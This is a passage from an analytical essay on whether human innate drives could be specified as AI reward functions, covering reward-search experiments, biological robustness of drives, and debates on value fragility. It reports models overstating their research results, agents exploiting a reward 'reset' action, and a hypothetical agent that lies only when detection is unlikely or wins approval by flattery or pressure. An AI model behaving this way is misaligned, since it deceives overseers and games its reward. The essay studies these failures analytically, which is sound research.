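Twelve numbers at ordinary computer precision take up 48 bytes, which allows about 10¹¹⁵ different reward functions, but 120 random guesses were enough to find a good one. Metoyer's heuristic explanation is that only four choices seem to matter much: whether each of the weights for picking things up and for using doors is positive, and whether each of those two needs stays empty once relieved. A random candidate has an even chance of getting each choice right, so about one in sixteen gets all four. Seven or eight of the 120 candidates should therefore do so, and the chance that none does is less than one in 2,000.

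Some evidence supports this. Among the random candidates, those with a positive weight on doors scored 0.204 on average and those with a negative weight 0.068, and the pattern for pickups was similar. But Metoyer noticed these patterns after seeing the results and did not test the heuristic separately.

The two winning reward functions also look quite different. The one from CMA-ES gives its largest weight, 0.966, to dropping objects, while the one from random search slightly penalises it. Their results did not clearly differ on the training tasks, but the CMA-ES function did clearly better on KeyCorridor, possibly because an agent can carry only one object and has to drop the key before picking up anything else. Reward functions that show no clear difference on one set of tasks may still differ on another.

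If the heuristic is right, the search needed only four bits of selection, although the specification is 384 bits long. Each candidate cost about nine cents, so Metoyer could have tried a million for around $85,000. Even a much rarer target would therefore have been affordable to find in worlds this small.

This weakens the premise that few alternatives would work, at least for simple tasks, but doesn't refute it for social drives. The four bits cover only the choices Metoyer left open. He had already chosen the four events, written the code that detects them, and decided that a reward should be the reduction of a need. A similar search for friendship would have to start with a detector for something like a friend, and nobody knows how to write one. The comparison with the hand-designed reward also suggests that such prior knowledge matters, since knowing which pickups and doors to count made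 a large difference on KeyCorridor.

The study is also small. It uses two training tasks, one held-out task, and one learning algorithm with one set of parameters. All three tasks involve keys and doors.

### An action that was missing from the search

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the winning CMA-ES reward and gave them an extra action that set all four needs to zero without penalty. Since the reward is the fall in V, taking this action at the start of an episode immediately yields about 0.64, the most that these drives can give in an entire episode.

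The score fell from 0.829 without the button to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 out of 20 to 4. The score with the button was also lower than the 0.286 that agents with no innate drives reached on the same task. But agents with the button collected slightly more reward from their drives, an average of 0.637 per episode compared with 0.592 for agents without it.

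Near the end of training, the agents pressed on 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random would. Their overall behaviour also stayed close to random. The formula suggests that the drives stopped helping because, after one press, the needs for picking up, dropping and using doors are at zero and never refill in this reward function. The agent then gets no encouragement to touch a key or a door, and only the need for new sights slowly returns.

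Metoyer had predicted the collapse from the formula before collecting the data. Anyone who thinks of a reset button can see that these drives would fail if the agent had one. The search could not select against this weakness, because no candidate had ever encountered such a button and resisting it would not have improved a reward function's score. Similarly, our taste for sugar evolved in a world without sweet shops. Metoyer recommends including likely exploits in the search environments, which should work for the exploits that designers think of.

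### People as designers

People design most of the reward functions in use, rather than finding them by automated search. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to solve Hungry–Thirsty. Participants chose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. The ten with the best agents earned a bonus. The first twelve people struggled, so the researchers shrank the grid for the rest.

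Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, meaning that even a perfect learner would have scored worse with it than with the plain rule of one point for being fed. Most of the mistakes showed up only in some layouts. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when food and water were in opposite corners.

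Participants usually went wrong by rating how good each state is and forgetting that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty because it is the best state, −1 to being hungry and thirsty because it is the worst, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty because it is all right. The best strategy under this reward is to stand by the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at every step. Of the participants, 83% talked about rewards in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

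The participants were mostly students and had only an hour, so experienced engineers might do better. But the task was also far easier than any the argument about AI is concerned with. The participants had four numbers to set and knew exactly what the goal was. Although the plain rule would have worked with any of the available algorithms, all but one of them made it more complicated.

Booth and colleagues also tested how well a reward function that suits one learner suits another. They trained agents with 5,196 versions of the four numbers and ranked the versions by how well the agents did. Then they changed a single setting, such as how much the learner discounts future rewards, and ranked them again. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12. They also compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions, and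 the agreement between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each version had only ten trials and many must have been about equally good. But the extreme cases are real, such as one reward function that scored about 94,000 with one discount setting and about 13,000 with another, each averaged over a thousand trials. The participants had the same problem. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded one that would have done much better with some standard algorithm.

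This is a problem for anyone who hopes to write out human drives and attach them to a different learner, because even a perfect copy might produce different behaviour. More encouragingly, the plain rule itself was the best of the 107 reward functions for two of the modern algorithms. We would expect this if better learners need less help from the reward function. In that case, designers might be able to leave out the parts of human drives that only make up for the limits of human learning, if they could tell which parts those are.

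### Language models as designers

A language model can write reward functions as program code. Eureka, which Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, made this approach popular. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the code of the simulated environment, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trained an agent with each, reported the results to GPT-4, and asked it to improve on the best one. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the results reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 environments, one of which involved getting a robot hand to spin a pen. According to *MLREF* (2026), a full search took only 80 training runs.

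GPT-4 did so well because it was trained on a great deal of code and could produce a rough version of a reward for spinning a pen. Eighty random strings of characters would almost certainly not include a working program. Levin's measure of difficulty allows for this kind of shortcut. Whether a similar shortcut exists for human drives depends on whether existing text contains the relevant information, and nobody has published code for a drive such as shame.

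Eureka also needed a fitness function to choose the best candidate, and its users had to write one for every task. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) calls this a "chicken-and-egg dilemma", because anyone who could write a good fitness function could arguably write a good reward function just as easily. Its main example is good driving, which people recognise when they see it but can't reduce to a formula.

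REvolve uses human judgments as the fitness function. GPT-4 writes the candidate reward functions and creates new ones by changing one part of an existing function or combining parts from two. After the agents have trained, volunteers watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better one, and tick boxes to say what they liked or disliked. A formula from chess ratings turns the choices into scores. The search ran for seven generations of 16 candidates, with ten volunteers per generation judging 20 pairs each, for a total of about 1,400 comparisons. For driving, each generation also took about 50 hours on 16 high-end processors.

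A new group of volunteers then compared the finished drivers. On the chess-style scale, where everyone starts at 1,500, the ratings were:

| Driver | Rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1586 |
| REvolve, judged by people | 1575 |
| REvolve, judged by a written fitness function | 1529 |
| Eureka, judged by people | 1499 |
| Eureka, judged by a written fitness function | 1411 |
| Reward function written by experts | 1397 |

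Human judgement helped both systems, and the best agent came close to the human driver. In a new setting with heavier traffic, an agent trained from scratch with the same reward function lasted an average of 135 steps out of 1,000, while the human driver lasted all 1,000. Hazra and colleagues suspect that the problem was the agent's vision rather than its reward, because it sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars.

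The written fitness function barely reflected this failure, giving the human 0.75 and the agent 0.68. This illustrates their point that such a measure is hard to write, even for people who have thought about it carefully.

### How far the circularity goes

The dilemma applies to driving, but not to every task. In the bird experiment, the fitness measure was a count of worms, which was easy to write but useless as a reward. A search found a useful reward that was harder to guess. A fitness measure only has to rank finished lifetimes, while a reward function also has to guide a particular learner, step by step, toward a lifetime that ranks well. When a goal is easy to measure but hard to teach, a search does most of the reward design.

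The hard part of searching for a reward function that makes an agent care about people is measuring whether the agent does. Nobody had to define fitness for evolution, but a designer has to define caring, and if the definition is wrong, a more powerful search will find reward functions that fit it more closely.

Having people judge behavior removes the need for a formula, and this worked in REvolve. But volunteers can only judge what is in the clips. Half a minute of video can show that a car brakes too hard, but not whether an agent cares about people or behaves well because someone is watching.

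Most of the newer systems improve the search but don't address this problem. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges candidates in a tree and explores the promising branches. When it reran REvolve for comparison, it replaced the human judges with automatic feedback. *R²E* (2026) assigns some copies of the language model to explore and others to refine, and criticises REvolve for relying on costly human feedback. *EvoNav* (2026), which concerns robots moving through crowds, starts its search from a simple reward function based on one that people had written.

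Some projects use the language model for part of the judging. In the system R*, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes, the model writes small programs that compare stretches of behaviour, and the system adjusts the numbers in each reward function to fit the results. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small version of Eureka that runs on GPT-6 Astra, with two rounds of two candidates each. After training, the model receives the results and chooses the better candidate and how to continue. This saves human effort, and a model trained on a lot of writing about people may judge many things fairly well. But the result can be no better than the model's judgement of good behaviour, and if that judgement is already good enough, the designers already have most of what they were searching for.

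*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) builds on REvolve but evolves the learning rule instead of the reward. The best rules performed about as well as standard ones. Booth and colleagues found that a good reward for one learner may be a poor one for another, so they suggest that it may be better to search for the reward and the learning rule together. That would enlarge the search, but it would also be closer to evolution, in which brains and drives changed at the same time.

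### AI systems as researchers

Designers could also ask AI systems to research drives and find an approach that people haven't thought of. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes an experiment that bears on this indirectly. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models hadn't seen the published method. They could run their own experiments and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

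GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to that method, so their results don't show that they could have invented it.

This is one test with one target, and it may soon be out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities such research requires are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. But in Epoch's test the models could measure whether a method improved performance. They would have no such measurement if they were looking for drives that make an agent care about people, and their habit of overstating results would be much harder to catch.

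## How exact the drives must be, and under which conditions they work

Someone copying a specification of human drives could make a mistake, or could copy it perfectly but run it in a learner or a world that it doesn't suit. Biologists distinguish mutational robustness, an organism's ability to withstand changes in its own makeup, from environmental robustness, its ability to withstand changes in its surroundings. The premise that few alternatives would work, and only under certain conditions, needs evidence about both kinds of robustness.

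The length of a drive's description is a poor guide to how exact the drive must be or the conditions under which it works. Changing a single character can break a one-line rule, while a model with dozens of parameters can still work when most of them are far off.

### Stiff and sloppy parameters

A small network of genes helps fruit fly embryos form segments. George von Dassow and colleagues modelled the network with 48 parameters, such as reaction rates, and chose their values at random from wide ranges. About one set in 200 produced the right pattern for three key genes. If all 48 parameters mattered equally, each would have to work over about 90% of its range, which would be surprising.

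In *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008) instead think the result arises because the behaviour depends on only four or five combinations of parameters. If a random choice gets each of five combinations right 35% of the time and nothing else matters, the success rate is 0.35⁵, or about one in 190. A blind search then needs fewer than eight bits of selection, regardless of how many digits are needed to write down the 48 parameter values.

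A combination of parameters is stiff if a small change in it alters the behaviour a lot, and sloppy if even a large change makes little difference. To find out which are which, researchers add up the squared differences between the altered model's behaviour and the original's, and measure how sharply the total curves upwards in each direction. Each curvature is an eigenvalue λ of a matrix of second derivatives. The acceptable region is roughly an ellipsoid, and its width in each direction is proportional to 1/√λ. Daniels and colleagues estimate the tolerance as

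R ≈ ∏ √(λ_crit / λₙ), over every n with λₙ > λ_crit

where λ_crit = ε²/δ². Here ε is the largest acceptable change in behaviour and δ is how far the parameters may stray. If λ_crit is 1 and three eigenvalues are 100, the tolerance is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. Eigenvalues below λ_crit don't appear in the product, so adding a hundred sloppy parameters would lengthen the specification without making it any harder to find.

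*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of systems such as body clocks, metabolism and cell division. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters, and all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, which makes the ellipsoid over a thousand times as long in its sloppiest direction as in its stiffest.

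The stiff combinations usually mix many parameters, so one can rarely pick out a few important parameters and ignore the rest. In one 48-parameter model, fitting the whole model to experiments left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet the model made good predictions. Measuring the parameters separately works much less well, because an error in a single value usually changes some stiff combination and often ruins the predictions.

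Metoyer's search looks similar, since perhaps four choices out of twelve numbers mattered. But the 17 models describe cell chemistry, and no comparable analysis of an animal's drives seems to exist. The method also only varies numbers within equations that are already roughly right, so it doesn't test the effect of leaving out an equation or connecting a detector to the wrong reaction.

### A changed sign and an undetected lie

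In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes describes a very short reward function that one small mistake would ruin. He imagines a program like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-learning system, that gets +1 for winning at Othello and −1 for losing. If someone swaps the signs, the program will become superhuman at losing. But the function tolerates some other changes, since doubling both numbers would not change the best strategy.

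The swapped sign would do little harm, since anyone who watched a game would notice it. The problem in Byrnes's other example is harder to notice. He compares "negative reward for lying" with "negative reward for getting caught lying". Most people would approve of only the first, but the two are the same rule, because a reward function can only penalise lies that are detected.

If a successful lie earns one point and a detected lie loses ten, lying raises the expected score whenever the chance of detection is below one in eleven. With a penalty of a hundred points, that threshold falls to one in 101. A finite penalty can remove the advantage of lying in every case only if the chance of detection never falls below some minimum. An agent that never lies and one that lies only when it's safe would also look equally honest to their testers.

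The rule does what its code specifies, and the code contains no copying errors. The problem is that what the detector can measure differs from what the designer meant, and more precise numbers wouldn't fix that.

### Damaged hunger

Damage to a biological drive often has milder effects than giving a reward the wrong sign. The melanocortin 4 receptor (MC4R) is a protein in the brain that helps suppress appetite. In *Loss of function mutations in the melanocortin 4 receptor*, Wade, Lam and colleagues (2021) studied the MC4R gene in 5,724 people born around Bristol in the early 1990s. They found 29 variants that change the protein. In laboratory tests, 14 of these weakened or disabled the receptor, 13 left it working normally, and two made it more active.

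About half of the changes did no measurable damage. The true share is probably lower, because selection tends to remove harmful variants before anyone can count them.

One person in 337 carried a damaging variant, always in only one of their two copies of the gene. At 18, carriers weighed on average 17.8 kilograms more than non-carriers, and 47% of them were overweight or obese, compared with 13% of non-carriers. The effect is large, but more than half of the carriers weren't overweight. *Obesity genetics in mouse and human* reports that people with two damaged copies always develop severe obesity early in life, and that how hungry they are depends on how much of the receptor's function they have lost.

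These mutations increase hunger without reversing it or attaching it to something other than food. People have two copies of most genes, and a protein's effect often depends on how much of it there is, so an error often just makes the effect stronger or weaker. Ordinary program code lacks this property unless a programmer builds it in. The tolerance for errors therefore depends on how the specification is written as well as on what it describes.

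The effect of the damage also depends on the environment. Wade and colleagues cite an earlier study of families in which carriers of the same mutation differed in obesity from one generation to the next, probably because their food or habits had changed.

### Voles with and without the receptors

Social drives are closer to what AI designers want, and the best genetic evidence about them comes from voles. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while meadow voles mostly live alone and mate with several partners. For *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to add copies of the prairie vole's gene for a vasopressin receptor to part of the meadow vole's reward system. This roughly tripled the amount of receptor there, to about the prairie vole's level. Each male then spent 24 hours with a female. Afterwards, all 11 treated males huddled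 more with their partner than with a stranger, as did 12 of the 20 control males.

A single gene can thus turn one social drive into something like another, but that doesn't mean a pair bond takes only one gene's worth of information. A drug that blocks a dopamine receptor abolished the new preference, as it does in prairie voles, so the added receptors work through a reward circuit that meadow voles already have. Such a small change was effective because nearly everything it needed was already in place. It did not extend to parental care, since the treated males did not retrieve or groom pups any more than the others did.

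Prairie voles can form pairs without the oxytocin receptor. Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, bred three lines of voles that lacked a working gene for it. After a week together, males and females from all three lines preferred their partners to strangers. The result was surprising, since researchers had long thought the receptor was necessary, mainly because drugs that block it prevent bonding. The voles also looked after their young, though fewer litters survived to weaning. The pups of mothers without the receptor weighed less, probably because the mothers released less milk.

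Perhaps the drugs also acted on other receptors, and the oxytocin receptor was never essential. Or perhaps voles that lack it from conception develop some other way to bond. The researchers looked for signs of such compensation and found none, but they couldn't rule out subtler changes. If the growing brain does compensate for missing parts, some of the tolerance comes from development, and a programmer who copied only the drives would lose it.

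More detailed tests found that the oxytocin receptor does matter. Reviewers of *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* noted that voles without it take longer to form a preference for a partner. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, females without it also struggle to befriend other females, and when they do, they aren't motivated to spend time with friends over strangers. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that females without the receptor preferred their partners after only six hours. They tested nine males without the receptor after five days, and five strongly preferred the partner and three the stranger. All ten normal males preferred the partner.

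Nine animals are too few to give a reliable percentage. Still, whether a vole's drives work without the receptor depends on which behaviour you test and how long you wait. The same would be true of an artificial agent. Testers who checked only whether it helped its regular users might miss a change in how it treated strangers.

### Differences among people

Human genomes provide a much larger natural experiment. Apart from identical twins, no two people have exactly the same DNA specifying their innate drives, and every child has dozens of new mutations. Most people still grow up to care about somebody, so a great many specifications close to any one person's must also work.

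The tolerance has limits. Estimates often put psychopathy, a condition marked by a lack of empathy, at around one adult in a hundred. We can't attribute all of this to genes, because upbringing differs too.

Even if we knew the failure rate precisely, we would learn only about specifications close to one that works. Everyone alive descends from ancestors whose drives were good enough for them to have children, so people are far from a random sample of candidates. Human variation suggests that a designer who already had a human specification could make some small mistakes in it and still get an acceptable result, but we can't use that variation to estimate how rare acceptable candidates are for someone starting from scratch.

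The standard for an AI might also be stricter, because laws, neighbours and a lack of power restrain most people with little empathy but might not restrain a very capable machine. A stricter standard means a smaller ε in the formula for tolerance. With three stiff directions, halving ε cuts the tolerance to an eighth, and it may also make some sloppy directions stiff.

### Whether value is fragile

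Yudkowsky argues for a very strict standard in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He claims that human values have many parts and that losing just one could make the future nearly worthless. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time. He claims that more than one part is essential in this way, but not that every part is.

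Yudkowsky's argument is about what a powerful agent ultimately wants, while a reward function shapes those wants through learning. Learning can correct some errors in the reward function. If the innate face detector responded to a slightly wider triangle of dark blobs, a baby would probably still learn to recognise the same parents. Learning can also magnify an error, as with the reward for undetected lies. So even if Yudkowsky is right that values are fragile, the drives that produce them could be more or less fragile than the values themselves.

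Some critics reply that an AI doesn't need all our values. A kind, fair, honest and cooperative AI could lack boredom and any taste for music, and people could still pursue those values for themselves. They add that an AI, like our ancestors, would live among others who treat it according to whether they can trust it. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks these critics are being wishful and misunderstand where human niceness comes from.

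The critics seem right that an AI could do without boredom if it left people free to choose their own lives. But the requirement to leave people free would then have to be specified correctly. An agent that respected every choice, including those it had manipulated people into making, would be of little use. The critics' argument shortens the list of essential values, but it doesn't show that the remaining ones need not be exact.

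### Essential features and accidents

A designer would mostly have to guess which features of human drives are essential and which are accidental, because researchers can't ethically remove a receptor from people and see what changes, as they can with voles. A liking for sugar and the pain of a stubbed toe look dispensable, although empathy may depend on having felt pain oneself.

In a discussion with Alexander, Yudkowsky said that humans evolved an "internal language" in which a person's morality, among other things, can be written, rather than morality itself. Warriors who admired killing their neighbours presumably had much the same innate drives as people who now campaign for human rights. If so, a designer might copy everything innate and still get an agent with the warriors' morality.

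The feature that designers want most, an aversion that holds even when the agent won't get caught, might be an accident in humans. Alexander suggested that our ancestors weren't smart enough to make good use of the exception "unless I get caught", so evolution gave them a plain aversion to certain acts. Yudkowsky treated this as part of a broader pattern, in which it is easier to mutate an animal into disliking rotten food than to give it the knowledge of how rotten food reduces its number of offspring. He added that people arguably have an imperfect version of the exception, as children show when they test what they can get away with.

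On this account, plain honesty results partly from limited intelligence. A designer who reran evolution with much cleverer animals might get the exception in full, and would then miss the target because the animals were cleverer.

### Cues that used to be reliable

Innate drives are specified in terms of cues that an animal can detect, and they depend on the environment to link those cues to something useful. For our ancestors, sweetness usually meant ripe fruit. The drive's description can be short because it only has to specify the taste. But for the same reason, the drive also rewards people for eating sweets, and even artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy.

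Herring gull chicks peck at their parents' beaks to get food. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, found that a thin red rod with white bands made them peck more than a realistic model of a gull's head did. Some birds will also try to sit on an enormous artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call such objects supernormal stimuli. If no parent ever had a beak like Tinbergen's rod, a detector for redness and contrast needed no upper limit, and adding a limit would have made the genome longer without helping any chick. The reset action in Metoyer's experiment exposed a similar gap in an artificial reward function.

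Drives with shorter descriptions are therefore often less robust to changes in the environment. The genome could leave out any distinction that never mattered in ancestral conditions, and some of those distinctions matter now.

Contraception, which lets people have sex without having children, is the usual example of drives failing in a new environment, but people also want children for their own sake. In *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, the blogger dynomight took seven evolved goals from a psychological model and scored how strongly modern people still pursue each. Status got 10 out of 10, physical needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and the average of all seven was 8.2. Dynomight admits the scores are made up, but the general impression that most of these drives survived the move to cities is hard to dispute.

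However, people pass up a very effective way to reproduce. One Dutch sperm donor may have a thousand biological children, and hardly anyone tries to copy him. Nothing like donating sperm existed when our drives evolved, so no drive makes it attractive. dynomight concludes that evolution did quite well at making us pursue intermediate goals, but that pursuing them no longer reliably leads to reproduction.

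One of dynomight's readers suggested that people accept some substitutes much more readily than others. Most would happily eat a sweet with no calories but would be horrified by the idea of raising a fake child. If social drives are harder to satisfy with substitutes than the drive for sugar is, that would be good news for anyone who wanted to copy those social drives. This is only an impression, though, and many people now have AI companions.

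### Soares, Sotala and Cannell

People disagree about whether all this counts as a failure. Soares argues that people plainly don't pursue genetic fitness. If someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes, you would refuse. Most parents would still love their children if the children somehow lost their genomes. More controversially, he claims that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way we value fitness.

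Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, replies that evolution never selected for fitness as such. It selected for particular traits, and fitness measures how strongly it favoured them. Factory soot made dark colouring an advantage for England's peppered moths, and cleaner air later made it a disadvantage. A breeder who likes pale moths selects for paleness, and it would be odd to say the breeder selects for fitness. Evolution selected for wanting sex, children, respect and many other things, and people still want them.

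Sotala also questions the contraception example. Foragers limited family size long before modern contraception, sometimes through infanticide or neglect, so ancestral humans already needed a separate desire to keep their children. This is a good point, but infanticide is a poor substitute for contraception because the mother has already gone through a dangerous and physically demanding pregnancy. Modern contraception therefore still changed a great deal.

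Another objection to Sotala is that an old drive can produce radically new behaviour. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually eradicated smallpox, motivated by much the same fear of death and concern for others as before. Sotala answers that ancient people would have understood the motive and might have celebrated the doctors. A designer would be pleased with an AI whose drives generalised like that. But smallpox is a favourable example, because the same drives have also led people to make new kinds of weapons.

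In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell prefers to count people, and by that measure he estimates that humans have done more than ten thousand times as well as a typical great ape species. He argues that if intelligence usually led animals to stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other clever species that had died out, but we don't.

Critics answered that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more young than their rivals will spread even if it makes everyone in the species less fertile and the species dies out. Cannell calls this a nitpick because, he says, humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. His count is relevant to whether a mismatch has to be disastrous, but it covers one species, which has had reliable contraception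 for only a few generations.

The three mostly measure different things. Soares compares what people want with what selection rewarded, Sotala compares it with what their ancestors wanted, and Cannell looks at the results so far. Sotala's kind of success, where the drives persist, is not enough for an AI designer. Suppose designers reward an AI when people report that their lives are going well. In a new environment, the AI may still want good reports, as it did in training. But if it has also learned to get them by flattery or pressure, the designers have failed even though the drive survived.

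### What an upbringing needs

Ancestral conditions included parents, but Yudkowsky argues against relying on a good upbringing to make up for an imperfect set of drives, as many people hope it could. In his comparison, an upbringing is like the cold weather that makes some animals grow thicker fur, because it can bring out kindness only in a learner with the machinery to respond.

His historical example is the Soviet attempt to raise a new kind of human being. He says it failed because children had no innate parts that matched the signals they were getting, so they grew up to be ordinary people. The example shows at most that there are limits to what upbringing can produce. The attempt wasn't a controlled experiment, and much else was going on in the Soviet Union.

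Alexander offered another explanation of why children stop stealing that needs less innate machinery. A five-year-old who steals biscuits is bad at judging when stealing is safe, so even the thefts that seem safe end in punishment. The child's brain tries both "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", settles on the first, and rarely reconsiders. Yudkowsky agreed that something like this could happen with an arbitrary rule, such as never pressing a red button, but he thought the evidence for innate machinery was overwhelming in the case of theft and punishment.

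If Alexander's explanation is even partly right, honesty depends on the learner going through a stage when it has something to gain by cheating but can't yet predict its overseers well. An AI that could already predict them well when it first had something to gain would skip that stage.

In a more controlled test, again with voles, Barrett, Arambula and Young (2015), in *The oxytocin system promotes resilience to the effects of neonatal isolation*, isolated prairie vole pups for three hours a day during their first two weeks. As adults, the isolated females were worse at forming a preference for a partner, although the density of oxytocin receptors in their brains hadn't changed. Among the isolated females, those with more of these receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, spent more time huddling with their partners. The drive therefore seems to need suitable early experience,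 and innate differences may affect how much bad experience an animal can tolerate.

### Human drives in a machine

Even if designers gave an AI a perfect copy of human drives, the parts that concern hunger, warmth and injury would have nothing to detect unless the AI had a real or simulated body. Leaving those parts out could impair empathy, which in Yudkowsky's sketch makes use of a person's own feelings. A machine that had never felt pain might accurately predict what someone will do after dropping a rock on their foot, but lack the feelings it would need to empathize with them.

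Human social drives could also go wrong in an AI that has no childhood. Goslings imprint on their mother only because she is usually nearby soon after they hatch. Human social drives may depend on similar coincidences, such as caregivers being the first faces a baby sees. An AI that starts with millions of simultaneous conversations, or with recordings, could attach the same drives to something else.

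Peers also matter if our social instincts evolved among people who were evenly matched at deceiving and detecting deception. An AI might have no equals, be able to copy itself, or deceive people with little risk. Yudkowsky also speculated that children who never suffer consequences for being bad may have an innate response to that, suited to the life of a spoiled aristocrat. If human drives include such a response, copying them more accurately would create more danger in an AI that nobody can punish.

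Designers could try to supply the missing conditions with a simulated body, a slow childhood and other agents of similar ability. They would then have to get these right too, and a faithful childhood would make each candidate set of drives slow to test. Drives that take a few hundred kilobytes to describe might work only in a world that takes far more to describe.

Designers could also look for drives that work under many different conditions, and a result from biochemistry is mildly encouraging. Cyanobacteria have a daily clock that keeps time between 25 and 35 °C, although the underlying reactions should run about twice as fast at 35 °C. In a model of part of the clock with 36 parameters, Daniels and colleagues found that different parameter values work at different temperatures, but the acceptable regions overlap. Requiring the model to work at three temperatures at once added only about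 one stiff direction.

If drives behave like the clock, training an agent in varied bodies and societies might not make acceptable reward functions much rarer. But the researchers could choose in advance the temperatures at which the clock had to work. Designers of an AI would also have to include the situation in which it is more powerful than the people around it, and they can't safely create that situation.

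## Copying human drives from brains or behaviour

Evolution produced human drives long ago, and every living person has them. Designers might be able to identify these drives by studying brains or behaviour, without repeating the evolutionary search.

When someone asked Cannell whether he would use evolutionary simulations to discover agents that care about others, he said no, because the Wright brothers didn't rerun the evolution of birds. They saw that birds bank by twisting their wings, and built an aeroplane that could do the same, a technique called wing-warping. Cannell added that deep learning didn't come out of simulated evolution either, and that even loose reverse engineering is enormously faster than simulating evolution.

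### What corresponds to wing-warping

The analogy is fair, but wing-warping was unusually easy to copy. You can see from the ground that a bird twists its wings, and the effect on its flight is immediate. In 1899 the Wrights tried the idea on a kite with a wingspan of about five feet. They could ignore feathers and flapping because twisting the wings works without them.

Orville Wright also recalled, decades later, that the brothers had usually thought of a principle first and then checked whether birds used it. If he remembered correctly, watching birds mostly confirmed ideas the brothers already had.

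Kindness is easy to see too, but adult kindness is the product of innate drives and decades of learning. Watching it therefore reveals little about the underlying mechanism, much as seeing that birds stay up reveals little about how they turn. The counterpart of wing-warping would be a small mechanism in the steering subsystem that makes another person's feelings matter to the learner. Designers would also need a counterpart of the kite, an inexpensive test of whether their version works.

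Cannell agreed with his questioner that someone would have to extract the human value system from the brain or solve the problem from first principles. He suspected that the second option might be easier. An AI could aim to increase people's ability to achieve whatever they want, without its designers having to model what that is. This goal is short to state, but it still faces the symbol grounding problem.

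### Byrnes's model of compassion

Byrnes has been looking for the mechanism since 2019 and taught himself neuroscience largely for that purpose. He wants pseudocode for the social drives that fits everyday behaviour, makes evolutionary sense and corresponds to real neurons. His current proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is in its third version. Its main example is a circuit for compassion and spite.

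Suppose your friend Zoe walks into the room looking miserable. Innate detectors in your brainstem respond to her face, voice or gait, but they are too crude to tell who she is. On Byrnes's account, they set off a "social attention reflex", which draws your attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of your own body.

The next part is a predictor that your brain trained earlier on your own experience. Your cortex has learned a concept of misery and associates it with slumped shoulders and a flat voice. The predictor learns like the one for spiders, except that its training signal is your own displeasure. Eventually it fires when the concept of misery is active. Byrnes compares it to the simple probes that AI researchers train to locate a concept inside a neural network.

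When Zoe comes in, the reflex briefly disconnects your concepts of feelings from your own body. These concepts then settle on whatever best fits the rest of your thoughts, which are now about Zoe. The concept of misery becomes active because she looks miserable, so the predictor fires even if you feel fine. A gate in the steering subsystem lets the predictor's output through only during the reflex, so a signal that gets through indicates that somebody else seems unhappy.

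The predictor has to stop learning at such moments. Otherwise it would learn that Zoe's misery usually comes without any displeasure of your own, and would gradually stop responding to it. Byrnes proposes that the steering subsystem sets the predictor's learning rate to zero unless you are paying attention to your own body.

The steering subsystem then turns the signal into reward, using two more variables. Leaving out some details, the calculation is

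reward = f × a × p

where f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, a is your arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, and p is the pleasure the other person seems to feel. If f is 1, a is 0.5 and p is −0.8, the reward is −0.4. Zoe's misery is then unpleasant for you, and you have a reason to cheer her up. If she were an enemy, with f at −1, the same misery would give you a reward of 0.4. The circuit would thus produce compassion towards friends, and spite and schadenfreude towards enemies.

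The circuit would also make you want people to like you. Your reflex fires strongly when someone looks you in the eye or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. Much of the circuit's reward therefore depends on how people feel when they think about you, so you learn to seek their approval. The arousal term would explain why praise from an intimidating boss can matter more than praise from a stranger.

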